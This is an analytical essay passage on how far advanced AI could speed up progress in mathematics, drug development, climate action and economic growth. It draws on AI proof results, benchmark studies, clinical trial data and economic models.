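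OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence about unaided machines. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI published results on 372 of them and claimed to have fully solved 63% of those. OpenAI says that almost every result came from one AI agent working from one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

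Some of the proofs impressed the people whose methods they used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Two of the solutions used it, on problems that he says "could not be farther apart", and he called both solutions deeply creative. The model hadn't invented the trick, but Sauer remarks that mathematicians also tend to reuse only a few tricks.

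By OpenAI's own figures, the model fully solved only about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had selected for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. No human had solved any of the problems in either set, and few mathematicians could expect to solve even one of them with $300 worth of their time.

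### Why cheap checking helps so much

Lean can check proofs automatically, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts without rewarding proofs that are persuasive but wrong. Human reviewers are much slower. Anthropic, which used AI to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, notes that evaluating a new result can take years.

AI has also made translation into Lean much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates how long people would have needed to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier-Stokes paper. It assumes 800 hours a page, 20 times the effort for a page of an undergraduate textbook, which comes to 132,800 hours of work. OpenAI needed 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, people would still have needed 13,280 hours.

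Checking helps with the search for a proof as well. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof each time it tries. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*

With 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. A model that fails on nearly every attempt can therefore almost certainly find the proof, as long as there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

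The checker has to be accurate as well as inexpensive to run. If about five of 5,000 attempts are correct, and a reviewer accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong attempts will pass. An accepted attempt picked at random then has a 1 in 11 chance of being correct. More attempts wouldn't improve those odds, because accepted wrong attempts would increase in the same proportion as correct ones.

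Long arguments depend even more on accurate checking. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules in the proof. If each module independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of hiding an error, the whole proof would have about a 1-in-40-million chance of being sound. Lean catches errors in every module, so a model that makes mistakes can still produce a sound proof.

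Mathematics also needs no experiments. A mathematician stuck on a theorem has all the definitions from the start and doesn't have to wait for a cell culture to grow or an election to take place, so a better mind, or more thinking, can make progress straight away.

Few other fields have all these advantages, though several have some. Software developers can test a program in seconds, but ordinary tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. Formal methods can do better for some tasks, such as proving that a set of security policies is consistent. Codebreakers know they have the right key when a message becomes readable. Engineers can test a design cheaply in a simulation, but the results are only as accurate as the simulation. Medical researchers eventually have to test a drug on patients. A government that changes its tax system may never find out what would have happened otherwise,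 and people will disagree about what counts as success.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Checking can also hide how unreliable a model is. Google researchers Kelly and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this unreliability. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, those five averaged 86%.

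A small error rate per try can produce such a gap. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a model tends to miss the same questions repeatedly. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

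Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and miss the worst. Mathematics is an extreme case, because one correct proof is enough and a thousand failed attempts use up only computing time. An AI running a power grid couldn't discard its failures like this. The exam somewhat exaggerates the problem, since its questions come from known failures, and people make careless mistakes too. Still, a machine doesn't outperform people in practically every field if it can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but also misread a simple picture.

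### Whether other fields will follow

One interpretation of the results is that mathematics is only the first field AI will master. djbinder recalls that only a few years ago, people were mocking leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, expects the methods to generalize to anything "you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives progress in mathematics as a major reason for his shorter forecast.

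Marcus thinks mathematics is a special case. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library that hundreds or thousands of people spent years building, and biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which he describes as brute force that generalized to little else. Kai Williams, who takes neither side, imagines a world where AI solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

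The comparison with Deep Blue isn't very convincing, since Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about law. Brute force is also a poor description of OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single agent in a few hours. Lean only checks ideas, so it could confirm that the chain of theta lifts worked, but something else had to come up with the chain first. Marcus also observes that Anthropic's share price hardly moved after the Riemann announcement, but share prices reflect expected profits, and a theorem about primes earns almost nothing.

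His point about checking is much stronger, and evidence from other fields supports it so far. AI has only matched the best human forecasters, and when models designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. This gap between mathematics and other fields should persist as models improve if mathematics is a special case. It should close if other fields are following mathematics, starting with those such as software, where checks are easy to run but incomplete. On present evidence, it would be reasonable to expect AI to surpass the best people fairly soon wherever a computer can recognize a good answer, but unwise to assume the same about work whose quality takes years to judge.

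### What remains of the no-evidence objection

The 2026 results refute the claim that no evidence shows a machine can outperform talented people at deep intellectual work. Machines have solved mathematical problems that the best specialists had failed to solve, and far faster than specialists ever solved such problems. The results also refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people have already written, since nobody had written these proofs. Kevin Kelly asked what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence, and these results provide it for at least one field.

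The objection still holds for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a lead in mathematics doesn't show that anyone can build a machine with a similar lead in nearly everything else. Even within mathematics, the evidence for a vast lead is stronger for speed than for depth. People chose the problems, experts guided some of the most famous proofs, and the models failed to solve most of OpenAI's list.

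A critic can also accept every theorem but doubt that any will help with disease or poverty. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some uses to come once mathematicians understand the new ideas, or once people hand that task to AI as well.

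## How much faster medicine would advance

Medicine is a good test of whether intelligence is the bottleneck, because almost everyone wants cures, so conflicting interests get in the way less than they do with climate change or war. But biologists have to grow cells, treat patients and wait for results, while mathematicians can use software called Lean to check a proof within hours.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

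Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one extra worker or machine if everything else stayed the same. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. More intelligence would add little to a project limited by something other than ideas, just as more pilots would add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that might limit a project in this way.

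- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last result.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.
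- People impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set limits that no mind can get around, such as the speed of light.

In biology, Amodei thinks the first three matter most, and human constraints come in later, when researchers test treatments on patients. He expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, except for the physical laws, which are absolute. A smart enough researcher might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or find a way to make trials cheaper.

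### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He expects this to bring ways to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most genetic diseases and most mental illness, and prevent Alzheimer's disease. Cancer deaths and new cases might both fall by 95% or more, and people might live to about 150. He describes the list as a guess that will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

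Some of these predictions go beyond a century of progress at the past rate. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A hundred more years at that rate would reduce them by 87%, and a 95% reduction would take 148 years. He also points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But much of that rise came from preventing childhood deaths, which doesn't show that anyone can slow ageing.

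His main argument is that a few discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. They arrive about once a year, and most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He gives four reasons for thinking they would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

1. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill and not luck.
2. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.
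3. Successful projects often started small, so money probably wasn't what they lacked.
4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.

The CRISPR example is good evidence, because the facts were available and only the idea was missing. But it is easier in hindsight to see which of the many odd things bacteria do would prove useful. The people who make repeated discoveries may also have better laboratories. Amodei's example of mRNA vaccines counts partly against him, because somebody already had the idea and the discovery came late for lack of support.

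It is also uncertain whether ten times as many major discoveries would make medicine advance ten times as fast. If these discoveries account for half of progress, and the other half continues at its old pace, medicine would advance 5.5 times as fast. Amodei reaches ten because he thinks most other progress follows from these discoveries. It probably does, but turning a discovery into a treatment requires slow testing.

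He is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but open to the idea that it could produce 1,000 years' worth in five to ten. These positions are consistent. Suppose a treatment needs four six-month experiments, each depending on the one before. It would take at least two years to develop however many laboratories worked on it, but a thousand laboratories could develop a thousand such treatments in that time. Getting a century of progress in one year would require nearly everything to work the first time.

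Other readers find Amodei too cautious. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume that a million AIs would stay only slightly smarter than the best people for the whole period, when AI might well become radically smarter. In a footnote, Amodei agrees that AI will probably build better AI, but he expects factors other than intelligence to limit how much difference this makes. How much a radically smarter AI would add therefore depends on how much it could shorten the waiting.

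### Thinking time and waiting time

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

S = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Here *S* is how many times faster the whole job gets done, *f* is the share of the time that thinking takes, and *k* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. As a made-up example, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years spent on thinking and seven on trials. Then *f* is 0.3.

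| Change | Thinking | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.03 years | 7 years | 7.03 years | 1.4 |
| Trials cut to one year | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Both | 0.03 years | 1 year | 1.03 years | 9.7 |

If a new treatment takes three years of thinking and seven years of trials, a machine that thinks 100 times faster than people would cut the total from ten years to just over seven. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only 11 more days, so thinking a million times faster would hardly help more. Faster thinking would be far more valuable if trials took one year, because it would cut the total from four years to about one.

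The formula gives the time to develop one drug, not the number of drugs that companies can develop at once. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates tomorrow, and hospitals could test them all, patients would notice no difference for seven years. After that, ten times as many new drugs would arrive each year. This would be too late for someone dying of cancer today, but it would help a healthy 30-year-old a great deal. Testing all the candidates would take ten times as many volunteers, which might be impossible for a rare disease.

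The formula leaves out another benefit of intelligence, choosing better drugs to test. Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 tests it in 300 to 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites estimates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3. At those rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

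A mind that could always pick the successful drugs would produce about 15 times as many from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as it does now. Most of the potential gain is in the later phases. Raising the Phase 1 success rate from 70% to 90% would increase the number of successful drugs by less than a third, while doubling the Phase 2 success rate would double the number.

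### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In what they call a weak-link model, every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, illustrate this with a formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even if the amount of every task but one is infinite.

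The drug example is a special case. If σ is ½, the formula becomes

Y = 1/(Σ 1/Yᵢ)

If a drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of trials, the rates for thinking and trials are one third and one seventh of a drug per year. The formula then gives a combined rate of 1/(3 + 7), or one drug every ten years.

Jones and Tonetti used the model to examine American growth since 1950. They estimate that 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but never given them new tasks. If medicine works the same way, ever better software for designing molecules will add little until machines also take over some of the testing.

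Jones and Tonetti's projections are correspondingly slow. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which means the model stops working. Even in that scenario, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. The numbers are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated each year, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

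Critics mostly dispute the timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

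Amodei's idea of getting around a limit fits the model. Jones and Tonetti define a task by what it achieves, so tilling the soil has remained the same task while farmers have gone from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs to satellite-guided tractors. In medicine, one task is to find out whether a drug harms people. Researchers now do this with trials, but if a computer simulation ever became accurate enough, it could replace the trials and remove that weak link. So the economists and Amodei can agree about how bottlenecks work and still disagree by decades about when they will disappear.

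### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he criticizes a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how proteins fold within hours, orders proteins by post and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything ever written about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Similarly, he says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In his view, fast simulations don't avoid the problem, because someone has to check them against real cells, which live at their own pace.

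The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, writing that people gain knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. He returned to the book's scepticism about AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate. There he ridicules a scenario in which a superintelligence cures most diseases before it exterminates humanity. His argument about testing applies to both the cures and the extermination, since a machine would need experiments to develop medicines as well as weapons.

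These arguments refute the scenario in which everything happens within days, but Amodei rejects that scenario too. Kelly accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly, but he and Amodei disagree about how much. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that people who overrate intelligence forget data, experience and creativity. Amodei counts creativity as part of intelligence, so on that point they differ only in how they define the word, but data and experience do have to come from outside intelligence.

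Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, imagines everyone waking up with an IQ of 200. Their cars and power stations would work no better at first, and improving them would be hard because many machines already reach 15% to 40% of the highest efficiency that physics allows. The argument is good for engines but weaker for medicine, where no comparable limit is in sight for diseases that doctors can't treat at all.

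Amodei answers the argument from experiments by saying that AI would run them. He thinks powerful AI would be more like a "virtual biologist" who designs experiments, directs robots or human assistants and invents new ways to measure things than like the software he says critics imagine, which analyses other people's data. It might also learn more from each experiment and so need fewer. Some evidence for this already comes from AI research, where Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time for experiments as the best human experts. But those experiments ran on a chip, and laboratory work is much slower and messier.

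In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty describes what slows biological research. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The gut bacterium *E. coli* is the most studied microbe in the world, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions. If a biologist puts a plant gene into *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein from it. When researchers deleted an important gene in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal.

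Unexpected problems also waste time. One laboratory spent six months finding out that an experiment was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to notice an oily film in a dish to catch the leak.

McCarty agrees with Amodei about what the limits are, but thinks many of them are physical and that better tools have to come before AI can do its best work. For example, he suggests making DNA cheaper and replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. The price of a DNA letter fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but stopped falling around 2020. Clever researchers thought of these ideas, which supports Amodei's view that intelligence can get around limits. But even the faster bacterium would save only a day or two per experiment.

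In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) expects a superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. That seems more likely than either extreme. If so, the gains would be large, but any particular number, including Amodei's factor of ten, would be hard to defend.

### How short a trial could be

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on trials becoming shorter. He thinks researchers would need "a few tries" at each major problem. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish, several tries fit into five to ten years. With trials that last seven years, researchers would get only one try, and couldn't use what they learned from it before the decade ended.

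He has a good argument that trials can become shorter. He blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that extend life by a few months. The weaker the effect, the more patients it takes to distinguish it from chance. Suppose 2% of a group would develop a disease within a year, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual significance level. If the drug prevents a fifth of cases, a one-year trial needs about 17,000 people on the drug and as many on a placebo. If it prevents every case, the trial needs only about 400 in each group. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would make trials easier even if the rules stayed the same.

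The COVID vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. But conditions were unusually favourable because the disease was spreading so fast that a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups appeared within weeks, and governments were paying to speed up every step.

A highly effective drug can still have rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. If the harm takes five years to appear, they also have to wait that long. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) points out that drug development is slow partly on purpose, to make sure medicines are safe and effective.

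The time required also depends on the disease. A trial can show within days or weeks that a new antibiotic works. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease may have to be taken many years before symptoms would have begun, so testing it could take that long. Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei admits that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within a decade, they might not know it yet. He hopes for a reliable biological marker of ageing that trials could measure instead, but someone would first have to show that changing the marker makes people live longer, which could also take decades.

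### What AlphaFold changed

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape by experiment could take months or years. Amodei notes that AlphaFold did much better than decades of careful physics-based modelling. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Kelly underestimated how well a machine could predict protein folding, which was the first step in the scenario he mocked. But AlphaFold learned to do this from a public database of protein shapes that experimenters had spent about half a century building, so it also illustrates his point that the data have to come first.

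Few other problems in medicine come with data as good as AlphaFold's. An article in Timmerman Report calls AlphaFold a magnificent achievement in a field whose information was "unusually well suited to AI", and notes that most of the problems that decide whether a drug helps patients have much less data of that kind. The article shares an author with *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in a Nature journal. The review distinguishes finding a ligand, a molecule that binds to a protein, from finding a drug. A drug has to bind, but it also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and do no serious harm. Blocking the protein also has to improve the disease, and nobody can tell from the protein's shape whether it will.

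Dubach reports in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that AlphaFold's successors can model how a protein changes shape to accommodate a drug. They can also find hidden places for a drug to bind, including one that took experimenters 15 years to discover. Dubach considers it plausible but unproven that better predictions of structure will lead to better predictions of whether a drug works. Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind spin-off that develops these systems, aimed to start its first human trials in late 2026.

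### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI lists three such drugs that have reached Phase 3 or later.

| Drug | Condition | Stage | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus and Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | FDA decision expected in early 2027 | In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo |
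| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 with about 320 patients, results expected in October 2029 | In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL in 12 weeks on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials with 786 patients planned for each, results expected from late 2028 | None yet from Phase 3 |

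Zasocitinib clearly works, but it's unclear whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and aimed at a protein that was already a known target. Its research president says he wouldn't use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a compound the company identified in 2020.

Rentosertib is better evidence of what AI can contribute, because AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. A lead investigator says nobody had linked that protein to fibrosis before. But the earlier trial divided its 71 patients among a placebo group and more than one dose, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The Phase 3 trial will treat patients for a year.

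Other AI-discovered drugs have done badly. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS didn't get beyond an early trial. Fortune reports that a Recursion drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working.

AI-designed drugs seem to do better than others in Phase 1, though Bilodeau warns that the advantage may not last in later trials. AIplusInfo puts their success rate at 80% to 90%, against 40% to 65% for conventional drugs. The FDA's figure for all drugs is about 70%, which would make the advantage much smaller. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, so a high pass rate suggests that AI designs molecules the body tolerates, but it doesn't show that they treat the disease.

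Phase 2 trials, the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, remain the main obstacle. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report a Nature review's conclusion that AI-derived drugs stall at this stage as conventional ones do, and that AI's clinical impact has been "disappointingly limited". Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting drugs have got past Phase 2. The main reason seems to be poor data about how cells behave. The biotech writer Derek Lowe says researchers don't know how to clean up those data for machine learning, or whether it can be done.

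AI has not yet made the drug industry noticeably faster or more productive. The review's co-author writes in Timmerman Report that AI is visible throughout the industry but not in its productivity statistics. According to notes from a 2026 symposium, published in SDD Wiki's *AI in Drug Discovery*, it still takes ten years to get from the start of a project to approval, as it has for decades. The notes say that AI already works for choosing trial sites, enrolling patients and preparing documents for regulators, among other jobs. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Axios that he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with the largest costs, which come from running a trial at hundreds of sites around the world.

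This record is strong evidence against the companies' promises of much shorter timelines, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, or even today's models, because the drugs now in late trials came from much older systems. At the usual pace, a drug that a model started designing in December 2026 would reach patients around the end of 2036. Optimists can fairly cite that delay to explain why AI has not yet changed medicine, but Kelly said no amount of thinking would remove it.

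## Problems that need cooperation: climate change, poverty and conflict

Critics argue that a superintelligent machine's ideas wouldn't end climate change, poverty or war, because these problems persist as a result of interests, institutions and disagreement. People already know a good deal about how to cut emissions, and the world grows enough food for everyone. Alzheimer's disease is a different kind of problem, because nobody knows how to cure it.

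Altman said in 2023 that for a really powerful superintelligence, dealing with climate change "will not be particularly difficult", a remark included in MaRS's podcast episode *Infinity quest*. Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, disputes this kind of optimism in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (Project Syndicate, 2026). He imagines that in 2035, after spending $15 trillion, people switch on a superintelligence and ask how to live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to stop burning fossil fuels. When they ask how, it answers that they have had the roadmap since the early 2020s, and that following it takes more than $6 trillion of investment a year. Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem", not an information problem.

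Friedman's story assumes its conclusion, because the machine in it says nothing new. The $6 trillion is roughly what the job costs with known technology, and a cheaper way to do it would take less willpower. Whether governments would then act differently depends on how the costs and benefits are divided among them.

### Ten countries and the cost of cutting emissions

Suppose ten countries must each decide whether to cut their emissions. Cutting costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 minus 4, or 6. But a country that cuts alone loses 3, and even when the other nine cut, the tenth gains 9 by not cutting and only 6 by cutting. Each country does better by leaving the cuts to others, so none cuts. This is a collective action problem, and cleverer governments wouldn't escape it, because the governments in the example already understand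 their situation perfectly.

Now suppose an invention lowers the cost to 0.8. A country that cuts alone gains 0.2, so all ten cut without a treaty and each ends up with 9.2.

| Cost of cutting | Result of acting alone | Result if all ten act | Gain from staying out when the other nine act | Fewest countries that profit by acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
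| 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.2 | None | 1 |

The problem disappears only when the cost falls below the benefit to the country paying it. Halving the cost from 4 to 2 isn't enough, but it makes a treaty easier to sustain, because a penalty slightly above 1 would then keep every country in. At the original cost, the penalty would have to exceed 3.

Something like this has happened with solar power, whose cost fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Friedman says that China is building twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined, and that Uruguay's grid runs almost entirely on renewables. He offers them as examples of political will, but cheap power and lower fuel imports would appeal even to a government that did not care about the climate.

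Amodei expects AI to remove many of the objections to fighting climate change by making it far less costly and disruptive. He mentions clean energy, lab-grown meat and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The first two could become cheaper than what they replace, and people would then buy them out of self-interest. Carbon removal is harder because its main benefit is a slightly cooler climate, which everyone shares. Someone would still have to pay for it, so even a brilliant invention might not solve the collective action problem.

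Cheap technology also leaves some people worse off. A country as a whole may gain from closing its coal mines while the mining regions lose their income, and those regions may have enough influence to keep the mines open. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has suggested that AI might offer a solution to the climate crisis. Noah Gordon replies in *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (Jacobin, 2026) that technological progress may not change political relations quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe.

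Friedman's best argument is also about timing. Once an ice sheet starts to collapse irreversibly, nuclear fusion can't restore it. He recommends a carbon tax and a modern electricity grid now, though he admits that American politics makes both difficult. A government could adopt both and still welcome any invention that made them cheaper.

### The emissions AI causes and could save

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly 5% of emissions from energy. In its main scenario, generating electricity for data centres would emit about 300 million tonnes in that year. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could cut emissions by more, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, food and road transport, while adding 0.4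 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

These comparisons favour AI, but the savings are only possible, while the emissions are almost certain. The agency's estimate assumed wide adoption, and the agency saw no momentum that would ensure it. Data centres have also grown faster than expected. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032, enough to double the electricity consumption of the country's residential sector. Running constantly, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, close to the 1,700 or so in the energy agency's highest scenario for data centres worldwide in 2035.

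If gas plants supplied all that power, at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit some 640 million tonnes a year. People would then have to achieve almost half of the agency's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings just to offset the American data centres. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call reckless expansion in the race for AGI a bigger threat than an AI apocalypse in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. Dotson (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* that households might have to pay for the new infrastructure.

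The agency's figure covers only existing applications, so it excludes savings from anything new a superintelligence might invent. Still, it suggests that AI's effect on the climate over the next decade depends mostly on how people power data centres and whether they use AI to save energy.

### Knowledge scattered among people

A plan to make a poor country richer needs information that no planner has. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. For example, a farmer knows which part of a field floods, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will wait a week for an order.

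Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without having to know why. A central planner would have to find out how much tin each manufacturer could do without. The socialist calculation problem is the question of whether a planner could replace the market in this role.

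More computing power would help a planner with the calculation but wouldn't supply the facts. People often can't put what they know into words, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the knowledge inside organizations is tacit and unwritten. People also have reasons to mislead a planner. If a ministry hands out steel according to how much each factory says it needs, factories will ask for too much.

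The AI Futures Project regards social knowledge as a skill like any other, which AI could learn from less data as it improves. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an AI that learned better might work out a lot about society from them. This is plausible for habits that people reveal unintentionally, but people would be more careful about what they said if the AI's conclusions affected their taxes.

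Hayek's argument is strong against a superintelligence that runs an economy from the centre. It is much weaker against AI that advises farmers and shopkeepers, because they can combine its general knowledge with what they know about their own fields or customers.

### Amodei's hopes for poor countries

Amodei is more confident that AI can invent technologies than that it can reduce inequality and make economies grow. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He doubts that an AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, and he thinks governments shouldn't hand their economic policy to an AI even if it could. He also worries about corruption, because it deepens poverty, which breeds more corruption.

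His optimism rests partly on history. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century after planners made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat that record. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years.

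Growth of 20% a year would bring incomes close to China's current level only at the slow end of that range. An income of $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, slightly below China's roughly $13,000. Africa's population is also growing by about 2.5% a year, so if the 20% refers to total output, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

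East Asia's success is good evidence that policy matters, but weaker evidence that other governments lacked only the right advice, since information about export-led growth is easy to find. Some rulers reject good advice because the current arrangements make them rich, and an AI finance minister could do little about that without authority. Amodei recognizes the problem of persuading governments to use such advisers while respecting their right to decide for themselves. He also concedes that automation may make it harder for countries to industrialize. He remains hopeful, however. Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* reports his view that AI could bring growth of 10% a year in the developed world, and that India has a lot of catching up to do on top of that.

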